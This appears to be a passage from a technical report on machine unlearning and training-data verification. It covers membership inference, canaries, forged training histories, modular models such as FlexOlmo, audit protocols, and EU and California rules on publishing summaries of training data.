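Suppose a developer retrains an image generator without one person's portrait. If that was the only picture of the sitter online, the old model probably could not depict them from their name, so retraining hardly changes the images it produces. The deletion still achieves something, because the company no longer uses a picture that the sitter never agreed to share with it. Bogen and colleagues accept that this may be all a deletion request requires. Blocking outputs would not resolve a complaint about missing consent.

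If the sitter is a local politician who appears in hundreds of other photographs, the retrained model can still produce a likeness. To prevent that by removing data, the developer would have to find every picture of the sitter using face recognition, which makes mistakes. It would also have to decide what to do with group photographs and pictures where the sitter is in the background. Many of these pictures belong to other photographers, some of whom may want their work to be used.

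Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Although its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, it can draw a recognisable version of him because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character, such as those taken at Disney World. Even after a developer removes a person's likeness from a model, a user can supply it again by uploading a photograph of that person with a request.

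Removal can therefore satisfy a sitter who objects to the use of the portrait, but if the sitter fears fake pictures, it can't guarantee that nobody will make them. A filter that blocks requests for the sitter's likeness would do more to prevent fake pictures, even though the portrait's influence stays in the weights. However, the filter has to hold enough information about the sitter to recognise them, and it may also block pictures of people who look similar, or lawful satire of the politician.

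Defenders of suppression can point out that the law sometimes requires nothing more. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when Google had to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name, it had to remove them from its European versions. Bogen and colleagues note that the court did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. They expect courts and regulators to consider whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and to judge suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards.

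This argument is persuasive where the harm comes from other people seeing the output. A sitter whose old address no longer appears in any answer has most of what they need. The argument is much less persuasive where the copy itself is unlawful. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing song lyrics in its models, and a model that recites the lyrics again after compression was evidently still storing them. The same applies to personal data if the right to erasure extends to the weights. When the weights are public, suppression may not even keep the information out of answers, since users can remove the filter and may accidentally undo changes to the weights.

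Statements by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they do not alter finished models at one person's request. OpenAI's reply about the public figure's date of birth discussed only blocking it, and Anthropic's training setting does not change finished models. If a company did use unlearning for such a request, the person who made it would see the same result as with a filter, because in both cases the chatbot would stop giving the information.

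## Verifying that data has been removed

A chatbot's answers don't show whether its developer used unlearning or only a filter, so a deletion request needs a separate check. The data owner (in this research, anyone whose data is at stake) asks for the removal. The provider runs the model and reports that it has complied. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a hired expert or the data owner, checks the report.

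An auditor can investigate whether the provider ever trained on the item, whether the item still influences the model, and whether the provider carried out the procedure it promised, such as retraining. One answer does not establish the others, since a provider may faithfully run an unlearning method that removes very little of the item's influence. If a test finds no sign of the item, the provider may have removed it, never used it, or used it without leaving a detectable trace.

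What an auditor can check depends on access:

| Access | Typical checks | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Membership inference, planted markers, attempts to make the model reproduce the item | Any user, though often without the probabilities behind an answer |
| Internal activations | Comparing how the old and new models process the item | An auditor whom the provider admits |
| Weights | Further training or compression, to see whether the item returns | Anyone if the weights are public, otherwise an auditor whom the provider admits |
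| Training records | Repeating recorded training steps | The provider, and an auditor who can demand them |

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, warns that a model can pass one check and fail another. A provider can then publish only the favorable results, so the auditor should choose the tests.

### From the loss test to likelihood ratios

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues presented an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's outputs differ between items from its training data and other items. The method needed only those outputs, and they tested it on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets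 contained hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data can be sensitive.

The simplest test of whether a language model was trained on a text uses the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. The auditor picks a threshold and counts every text with a loss below it as training data. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard copyright notice has a low loss in almost any model, and an eccentric poem may have a high loss even in a model trained on it.

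A likelihood-ratio attack avoids this by comparing each text only with itself. The auditor trains many reference models, some on data that include the text and some on data that don't, and records the loss each of them gives it. This produces two distributions, and the auditor asks which of them fits the loss in the model under investigation:

```
ratio = Pr(observed loss | trained with the text) / Pr(observed loss | trained without it)
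```

Suppose a caption has an average loss of 2.1 in models trained with it and 2.3 in models trained without it. If its loss in the provider's model is 2.1 and the losses within each group vary little, the ratio is large and the caption was probably in the training data. If the losses within each group vary by much more than 0.2, the ratio stays near 1 and the test provides almost no evidence either way.

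In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this attack on a much larger scale than anyone before them. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a collection of up to 100 million web texts. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the score by only 0.2%.

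The score is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the attack more successful, although large developers commonly make a single pass. When the researchers trained a model with 140 million weights on the same data ten times, the score rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

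Even the strongest results contained many errors. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently marked as training data, 287 had not been used in training. Half of all the texts in that experiment were training data, so the error rate would be higher in a realistic search, where most candidates are not.

These figures are also better than an outsider could get with a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues knew the models' design and the data's source, and could train as many reference models as they liked. Earlier researchers had reported scores of about 0.8 without any reference models, but they used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so a test could separate the two groups by the events they mention. When other researchers removed this difference, the same tests often did barely better than guessing.

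Membership inference can also detect training data that extraction misses. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 members of the training set but could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So even if a provider shows that its model won't reproduce a text, a membership test might still detect that the text was in the training data.

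Fine-tuning data may be easier to detect than pretraining data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a test that examines the places where a model predicts the wrong word. If the model still gives the correct word an unusually high probability there, it has probably trained on the text. When GPT-2, a small and old language model, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the test identified 66.3% of the texts used for fine-tuning while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. The best earlier test identified 17.5% under the same conditions. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails may therefore leave much clearer evidence than one that trains a model on billions of crawled pages.

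### How little a negative result proves

Suppose a test catches 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The sitter knows that a developer trained on the portrait's caption, has asked for its removal, and thinks it equally likely that the developer complied or did nothing. The test finds no sign of the caption. If the caption is still in the model, this happens 95% of the time, and if it is gone, 99% of the time. The probability that it is still there is now:

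```
0.95 × 0.50 / (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.50) = 0.49
```

A developer that ignored the request would pass this test 19 times out of 20, so a pass is almost no evidence of deletion. A sitter who saw a 50% chance that the developer had ignored the request should still see a 49% chance after a pass.

A positive result is worth more, but how much depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. This table also includes a test as good as the one that Ilić and colleagues ran on fine-tuned GPT-2:

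| Members caught, at 1% false positives | Probability before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 49% | 83% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.96% | 4.8% |
| 66.3% | 50% | 25% | 98.5% |

Even with the much better test, a developer that passes still has a one in four chance of having kept the data.

A novelist can test many passages instead of one. If 100 passages all came back negative on the weaker test, and the results were independent, her 50% would fall to 1.6%. The true figure would be higher, though nobody could say by how much, because passages from one book share a style and a subject and usually entered the training data together.

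Comparing test results from the model before and after the request helps only with items that tested positive in the first place. A result can also change by chance. Hayes and colleagues found that the result for a text can flip when only the order of the training examples changes, so a caption that tested positive in the old model might test negative in a new one that the developer trained on exactly the same data.

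### An unknown false-positive rate

The calculation assumed a 1% false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a commercial model. To show that a low loss on her article is evidence that the company used it, a journalist has to know what loss the company's models would give the article if they had been trained without it. She would need to train such models, but she doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training even if she did.

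Researchers have tried three substitutes. One is to measure how often the test wrongly flags articles published after the model's cutoff date. But newer articles differ from older ones in topics and events, which also inflated the scores in earlier studies, so a low error rate on newer articles is little evidence that the test is right about her article.

Another method is to compare articles from just before the cutoff with articles from just after it. This reduces the difference between the two sets but covers only a few weeks of publications. The company may have copied her newspaper's site a year before the cutoff, in which case none of those articles were in the data. The official cutoff date may also be wrong.

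The third substitute, which researchers call dataset inference, compares published texts with versions that the author held back, such as earlier drafts. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions, the author concludes that the company trained on them. One objection is that a final version is usually better written than a draft. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" is just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model whose developer removed every page of the novels would still assign higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles use that name. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

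Membership tests have a related weakness. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows that tests which correctly identify an item in the training data often also flag similar items that were not in it. Suppose the photographer took twenty portraits of the sitter in one session and published one. If the test also flags the other nineteen, the developer's lawyer could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor. The auditor might still be right that the model has learned something about these pictures, but could no longer show which one the developer used.

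These arguments show, as Zhang, Das and colleagues intended, that membership inference can't prove a model was trained on particular data, but it can still provide a useful lead. A regulator with a suspicious test result and a server log showing the provider's crawler has reasonable grounds to demand the training data, which would settle the question without statistics.

### Markers drawn at random

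An owner who plans ahead can get a defensible false-positive rate. The photographer generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, and hides it in her page's code, where readers don't see it but a crawler copies it. This kind of random marker is called a canary. She keeps the other 999 strings secret. When a new model appears, she ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on each.

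If the developer did not train on her page, nothing connects the model with the string she drew. Whichever string has the lowest loss, the chance that her draw picked it was 1 in 1,000. In general, if she counts a rank among the lowest k of N candidates as a positive result:

```
false-positive rate ≤ k / N
```

A place among the ten lowest would give a rate of at most 1%. The rule holds for any model and training procedure because the randomness comes from her draw, not from the training. She therefore needs no reference models or knowledge of the other data. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article.

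The rule applies only if she draws every candidate with equal probability and her choice does not reach the model by another route. A string that looks like gibberish and that nobody quotes meets the second condition, but a memorable invented word might not. A court would also want evidence that she made the draw before publication, so it would help to deposit the list and the result with a notary.

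A positive result establishes that the model learned from some copy of her page, but not who made the copy.

The marker's main weakness is that it may leave no measurable trace. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, an invented sequence that appeared only once was barely detectable. Repeating the marker makes it easier to detect in the model, but software that removes duplicates from training data is then more likely to delete it. Filters for gibberish may discard even a single copy, and software that extracts the readable text from a page may skip hidden passages. The photographer can't find out whether her marker survived, so a negative result again proves nothing. Copyright traps, proposed by Meeus and colleagues, also hide invented text in a document so that its author can test for it later, but Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that they lack the rank test and so give no bound on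 false positives.

She must also have planted the canary before the crawler copied her page, because nobody can add one to a page already in Common Crawl's archive. The sitter has no page to put one on. Finally, ranking the strings requires the probabilities the model assigns to them, which chatbot providers often withhold.

Watermarking spreads the marker over a whole text. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and favours words from one of them as it writes or rewrites the text. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and the owner can test for it in the model's output. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work in which this test succeeded when 5% of the training text was watermarked. That could help a publisher whose archive makes up much of a fine-tuning dataset. A single novelist's work makes up far less than 5% of a large model's training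 data, and the novelist may not want software to alter her wording.

### Testing removal with markers

The same markers might also be used to check deletion. In the usual version, a user mixes specially marked examples with genuine ones, so that the trained model responds to the mark in a recognisable way. The user confirms that it does, then asks for the data to be removed, after which the response should disappear. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach for a provider that trains honestly on data its users upload but only pretends to unlearn it.

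The check works if the provider deletes all the user's data and retrains the model, because this removes both the marked and the genuine examples. With approximate unlearning, the check can fail. Wang and colleagues report that models lose marked examples much faster than genuine ones, so the mark can vanish completely while the user's real pictures still influence the model.

Their remedy is to hide a secret pattern in each genuine picture, so that there are no separate marked examples to lose. However, a model would not ordinarily learn such a faint pattern. The provider has to add a second training task to make the model learn it, so the provider must agree to the audit before training starts. A cooperative photo service might do that for its customers, but a developer that collected the portrait without asking would have little reason to.

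### Providers that imitate removal

A dishonest provider can ignore a deletion request and also prepare for an audit. To request a deletion, the sitter has to identify the portrait, which tells the provider exactly which item the auditor will ask about.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, sorted the existing defences against dishonest providers into two types, then designed unlearning procedures that get past both while the model retains information from the supposedly deleted data.

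Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measured how easily a provider can deceive auditors who see only a model's outputs. Their simulated providers left the inner part of the model untouched and changed only its answers about the items in the request, to resemble those of a retrained model. Three kinds of verifier tested the models, using accuracy, a likelihood-ratio attack, or a comparison of the answers before and after. On average, the verifiers accepted the false claim of removal in 97.0% of cases when the request covered a whole category of pictures, and in 97.7% when it covered individual pictures. No verifier did much better than the others, and the lowest rate of deception on any dataset was 94.2%.

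An output filter that an honest provider installs to protect the sitter could also give an auditor the right answers without showing whether the data has been removed from the weights.

Zhou and colleagues therefore propose looking at internal activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce while it processes a picture. Their verifier runs the original and the supposedly unlearned model on the deleted pictures and measures four changes: which units respond, how far the picture's internal representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same pictures, and how well it still fits with others of its kind. Because any update to a model changes its activations somewhat, the verifier makes the same measurements on similar pictures that the provider was allowed to keep. It accepts the provider's claim only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the deleted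 pictures than chance would explain.

This verifier rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. When the provider had used one of six unlearning methods, the verifier accepted the claim in 98.9% of cases for whole categories and 94.9% for individual pictures. It also rejected most models that the researchers had only trained further on the pictures in question, which changes the activations without removing anything.

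The auditor needs the original model, the new one, the deleted pictures, a comparison set of retained pictures, and software that exposes the activations of both models. The provider can keep the weights and training records secret. The method assumes that the software reports the activations truthfully, and it can't show that the audited model is the one the provider's customers use.

The tests covered several designs of image classifier, which sort small pictures into categories. None of the models generated text or images, and Zhou and colleagues name generative models as a next step. In the main tests on individual pictures, a request covered 10% of the training data, which would change the activations far more than one portrait among billions.

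Partial compliance often goes undetected. When a simulated provider removed only three quarters of the pictures in a request, the verifier accepted the claim of removal in 64.7% of cases, and in 84.2% when the request covered a whole category. The deceptions that the verifier caught so well did not involve altering the model's activations, which a provider that knew of the method could also try. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because the provider would have to imitate several kinds of change at once without knowing the auditor's comparison pictures. Their argument seems plausible, but it offers weaker assurance than the test results against simpler deceptions.

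### Forged training histories

Even an auditor with full access to the weights may be unable to tell which data produced them, because training on different data can produce the same weights, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted when they defined exact unlearning. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) build on this point in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Their argument starts with how a single training step works. The software takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each would change the weights, and applies the average.

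Suppose a model has one weight and trains on a batch of two pictures, one of them a portrait. The portrait would raise the weight by 4 and the other picture would raise it by 2, so the training step raises it by the average, 3. A batch of two different pictures that would raise it by 1 and 5 would produce the same weight without the portrait.

If a provider can find such a substitute for every batch that contained the portrait, it can write a false training history that omits the portrait but still leads to the model it already has. Thudi and colleagues show that this works approximately for standard small models. The provider could then claim to have unlearned the portrait without changing any weights. It could also use the false history to deny ever using the portrait, even if a membership test suggests otherwise.

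Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and the builder has an identical, unused brick from somebody else, it isn't obvious that the builder must take the castle apart. Similarly, if the weights could have come from data without the portrait, nothing in the weights themselves makes them "unlearned" or not. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure. An auditor can check a provider's claim to have run a certain algorithm, but can't determine whether data was unlearned by inspecting the finished model.

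Baluta and colleagues object that the substitute batches only approximate the original training step. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same step. An auditor can check these conditions quickly on a saved copy of the weights. They held for every copy tested, including copies that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, lists 55 such copies from three small image classifiers. Small errors also grow as training continues and lead to visibly different models. In a talk on the same work, Baluta suggests that courts could use the check to settle disputes between artists and AI companies "beyond reasonable doubt".

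The disagreement is about how much error an auditor should tolerate. Computers round numbers, and graphics cards may add them in a different order each time, so even an honest provider's training history doesn't reproduce exactly. If the auditor allows for these differences, a forger can submit a false history that stays within the allowed error.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from honestly repeating training steps with those from forging them. Honest repetition at standard precision on the same graphics card produced weights that differed by at most about a millionth. Forging entire batches produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest ones, which an auditor would notice. The gap was smaller with bfloat16, a less precise number format, where the errors from forged batches were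 only about 100 times larger than those from honest repetition.

Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier, since the other examples stay the same and dominate the average. When only one example was replaced, the forged errors ranged from the same size as the honest ones to nearly 100,000 times as large. The smallest occurred with bfloat16, and with examples on which the model already had a low loss. This case applies to a single portrait, but the forger would still have to succeed at every step that used the portrait, including early steps, where the errors tended to be larger.

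Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed auditor can detect the existing attacks, but say it is hard to decide how much mismatch to allow. In one example, an auditor who set the limit by testing on its own graphics card would reject an honest provider's history from a different card, because the mismatch was up to 100 times larger. If the provider trains with settings that fix the order of every calculation, and the auditor uses the same hardware and software, an honest provider's history will show no mismatch and Baluta's strict standard becomes practical. All these experiments used small models, the largest with fewer than 6 million weights.

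Baluta's reply weakens the practical threat of forged training histories more than it weakens the definition. Even if no false history can pass an audit, the auditor needs the true history to establish that, and the model's weights don't contain it. Some researchers want providers to prove each step cryptographically, as *zkUnlearner* (2025) does with safeguards against forged batches, but these proofs are also evidence about the procedure and have to come from the provider.

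### What each party could establish today

An individual can sometimes establish that a developer used their work. The best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, or a canary that the individual planted before the crawler copied the page. A membership test on an ordinary item is too weak, except perhaps when the developer fine-tuned a model on a small collection that included it. No individual can establish that a provider has removed something from a model on its own servers. They can only show that removal failed, for example if the chatbot gives their old address again. With public weights, they can also test whether compression or further training restores the removed information.

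A regulator can check more because it can demand more access. Data protection authorities in the EU can demand access to a company's data and the equipment that processes them, so they can search the training dataset for the portrait. To check whether the portrait's influence has been removed from the model, a regulator could run the old and new models itself and compare their activations, but nobody has shown that this works for a large generative model and a single item. It would do better to check the provider's removal procedure. If the provider retrained the model and kept its records, the regulator could repeat randomly chosen training steps and confirm that the batches didn't contain the portrait. If the provider used approximate unlearning, the regulator could confirm that the provider ran the method, but not that the method removed the portrait's influence.

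A court can decide a civil case without certainty. In a dispute over whether data was used for training, an order to disclose the training data would usually be more valuable than testing the model. If the developer had deleted that data, a canary with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would be strong evidence. A membership score without a defensible error rate should carry little weight. In a dispute over removal, the court could appoint an expert to supervise the retraining or inspect its records. If the provider kept no records, neither side may be able to prove what the model still contains, and the result could depend on who bears the burden of proof. The European Data Protection Board's position that developers must demonstrate a model's anonymity would favour a person shown in a training photograph. In a copyright claim, the photographer would normally have to prove that the developer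 copied her work.

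## Keeping data separable and training records checkable

Outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model whose data went into it, or whether the developer has since removed someone's data. Developers could make both easier to check by planning before training. They could keep each owner's data in a separate part of the system that they can delete, and keep records that let others check how they trained the model.

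### Documents outside the weights

The simplest way to keep a document deletable is to leave it out of training and put it in a searchable database, or retrieval store. When a user asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. If a newspaper withdraws an article, the developer deletes the article and its index entry without changing the model's weights, and later answers can't draw on it.

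Deleting the article removes it only from the retrieval store. The model learned to write from other text, usually web pages, which may include a copy of the article or long quotations from it. The article's contents can also reach the weights later if the company trains on users' conversations. Retrieval can replace only part of training. It works for facts and news, but a few retrieved passages won't teach a model a language it doesn't know.

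### One module per data owner

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, has built *FlexOlmo*, a language model in which each owner's data train a separate set of weights (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). It is based on a common design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several modules, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token.

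Ai2 first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer, initially identical to the public one. The owner trains only the new experts and their router entries, leaving all other weights frozen, then hands over the trained experts but keeps the data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the separately trained experts work together later.

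When the finished model processes a token, the router gives each owner's expert a score:

```
scoreᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ
```

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, rᵢ is the expert's router entry, and bᵢ is a negative number that keeps the expert from being chosen too often. The experts with the highest scores process the token. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's experts and router entries. The other owners' weights don't change, because they weren't trained on the withdrawn data.

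Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners with datasets such as news, code and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion weights.

| Model | News writing | Mathematics | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 76.0 | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| With all seven modules | 78.2 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| With all seven modules and a tuned router | 80.7 | 48.5 | 52.4 |

Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. Based on the table, removing all seven modules would bring back the public model, which scores less than 5 points lower in news writing but about 40 points lower in mathematics. A developer could therefore let a news publisher leave with little loss in performance, but the owner of a rare and useful dataset should expect more resistance.

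Separate training can also lower performance. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 using twice the computation. With equal computation, the joint model averaged only 46.3.

The public model stays in use no matter which owner withdraws, and it may have learned from some of that owner's text. Ai2 trained it on text from Common Crawl after a classifier removed pages it recognised as news or creative writing, but classifiers miss some pages, and a newspaper's sentences also appear in other people's posts. The optional router tuning may also leave a trace of an owner's data, because it adjusts all the router entries together, using public texts chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. To guarantee that the tuning leaves no trace, the developer would have to skip it or repeat it after each withdrawal.

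People may be able to extract training text from a module while it is in place. Shi and colleagues prompted the models with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on that dataset alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo. The public model, which had not seen the dataset, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. For private data, they recommend training the module with differential privacy.

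The main limitation for individuals is the size of a module. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, while a novel has about 100,000. A novelist would share a module with thousands of other writers, and removing her book alone would mean retraining that module, as with a shard in SISA. Her publisher, as the data owner, would probably decide whether to withdraw. If the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded them will keep their copies of the module.

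Another design tries to confine memorisation, rather than all learning, to removable weights. In this design, called memorisation sinks, each training document switches on its own small set of units. The same units switch on whenever the document comes up again, so its exact wording should collect there while general patterns go into the shared weights. After training, the developer switches these units off. That might satisfy a court order to stop storing a text, but not a sitter who objects to any training on their portrait, since its influence on the shared weights remains. The method also depends on recognising repeats. A slightly altered repost would switch on different units, and the wording common to both versions could then end up in the shared weights.

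### Committing to a dataset

A developer that wants to prove what it trained on can start by publishing a single hash of its dataset before training. To compute it, the developer runs every item through a hash function and combines the results. The published hash doesn't reveal the items, but changing any of them would produce a different hash, so the developer can't secretly alter the dataset later.

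If the developer combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, it can later prove that an item was on the list without showing the rest. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, such a proof needs about 33 hashes. If the list is sorted, the developer can also prove that a hash is absent by showing the two adjacent hashes it would fall between. This doesn't rule out edited copies of the file, which have different hashes.

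A commitment also doesn't show that the developer used the list. For that, somebody has to connect the list with the weights.

### Checking a declared training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol for making this connection. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. It must also have calculated the random seed for training from the data themselves:

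```
seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )
```

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can train on the same data more than once. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the developer later swaps the portrait for another picture in its records, the seed changes and reorders the whole dataset, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the records. This blocks the forged histories that Thudi and colleagues described, in which a provider picks a convenient substitute for each batch.

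The verifier then makes these checks:

1. It recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from it.
2. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, it takes 1% of the examples and measures the model's loss on them before and after. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. A checkpoint without this pattern probably did not come from training on the declared data.
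3. It measures how far the weights moved in each stretch and looks for outliers.
4. It repeats the training for suspicious stretches and for some chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. When they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. Fake intermediate checkpoints made to smooth over the jump failed the second check. That check also detected false claims that a model had been trained on more data than was actually used.

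Secret additions are harder to catch. The researchers added undeclared text to one stretch of training, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% of computer code. The second check missed both, because a verifier can't measure the loss on examples it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating the stretch confirmed the deception. A single portrait would hardly move the weights, so Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations. A developer could calculate the seed from a dataset without the portrait, follow the resulting order, and add the portrait to one batch.

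The loss measurements are cheap. The verifier needs four of them, each on 1% of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same example:

```
4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the original training
```

For a training run that cost $100 million, this comes to about $1.3 million. Repeating a tenth of the training would add $10 million, and the verifier needs hardware similar to the developer's. The study didn't test the protocol at that scale. Its largest model had a billion weights, although the pattern behind the second check became clearer as models grew. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model generates much of its own data during training and that data can't be hashed in advance.

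### Confidentiality and proofs of unlearning

The verifier in this protocol sees the developer's data, weights and code. To avoid this, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the verifier only hashes and having the developer load the actual files onto a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster, which has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, checks the files against the hashes, runs the verification and reports the result.

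Trusted hardware could do part of this work. Some chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can sign a statement of which program they ran. Such a chip could certify that a training program read only files on the committed list. An auditor would have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody had extracted the key.

A developer can use the same tools to document a deletion. The developer removes the portrait from its dataset, calculates a new seed, retrains the model and submits the new records. The verifier confirms that the portrait's hash is missing from the list and checks the run as before. This is good evidence, but it requires a full retraining. With cryptographic proofs, such as those zkUnlearner uses, a developer can convince a verifier without revealing the data, but Choi and colleagues judged general methods of this kind too slow to be practical for training large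 models.

### Copies and runs that nobody declared

A valid record of one training run doesn't prove that the developer didn't also train the model on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, warns that a developer could train on its own scraped data first and then on the trust's data. Calculating the starting weights from the declared data prevents this, because an already trained model would start from the wrong weights.

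The developer can also keep a copy of the portrait on another disk, or train a second model that it never submits for checking. It can even distil an undeclared model into the declared one, listing only the hidden model's outputs as training data. Ruling out a large secret training run would require monitoring the developer's chips, which is the wider subject of Shavit's paper. Monitoring would do little against secret fine-tuning on a few pictures, because that takes hardly any computation.

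### The AI Act's public summary

Besides the copyright policy it requires, Article 53 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
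|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images; a general description of the rest |
| Pages scraped by the provider or for it | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and of what kind |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
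| Users' data | Whether the provider used them, and from which services |

Small companies may list fewer domains. Providers give the total amount of data only in very broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must also describe how they respected opt-outs. Documents in a retrieval store don't count as training content unless the model learns from them.

An author can seldom learn from such a summary that a provider used a particular work. The photographer's site is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains. If her site is on a subdomain of her website builder's domain, the list would show only the builder's domain, which thousands of customers share. Even if the list included her own domain, she could not learn from it which pictures the provider kept.

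She has a better chance if the summary names a public dataset. If it names LAION-5B and she can get a copy, she can search the table for the web address of her portrait. A match would be a useful lead for a lawsuit because it would show that the provider had the link, though the download might have failed or a filter might have removed the picture.

The Commission recommends that providers also tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list. This would be more useful to the photographer than the summary itself, but it is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a summary is complete and accurate, but it does not investigate whether a provider used a particular work.

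Since January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. An illustrator may learn a dataset's source and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI has asked a federal appeals court to stop California from enforcing the law against it, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

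### What providers have published

The EU has required providers to publish a summary of training content for new models since August 2025, but large providers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller projects and companies, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The template asks yes-or-no questions about whether the provider used public datasets or crawlers. In its document, Microsoft answered one such question by saying that it follows privacy laws.

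Publication of summaries sped up when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 that week in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It considered summaries for another 46 models to be missing, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it calls this assessment preliminary.

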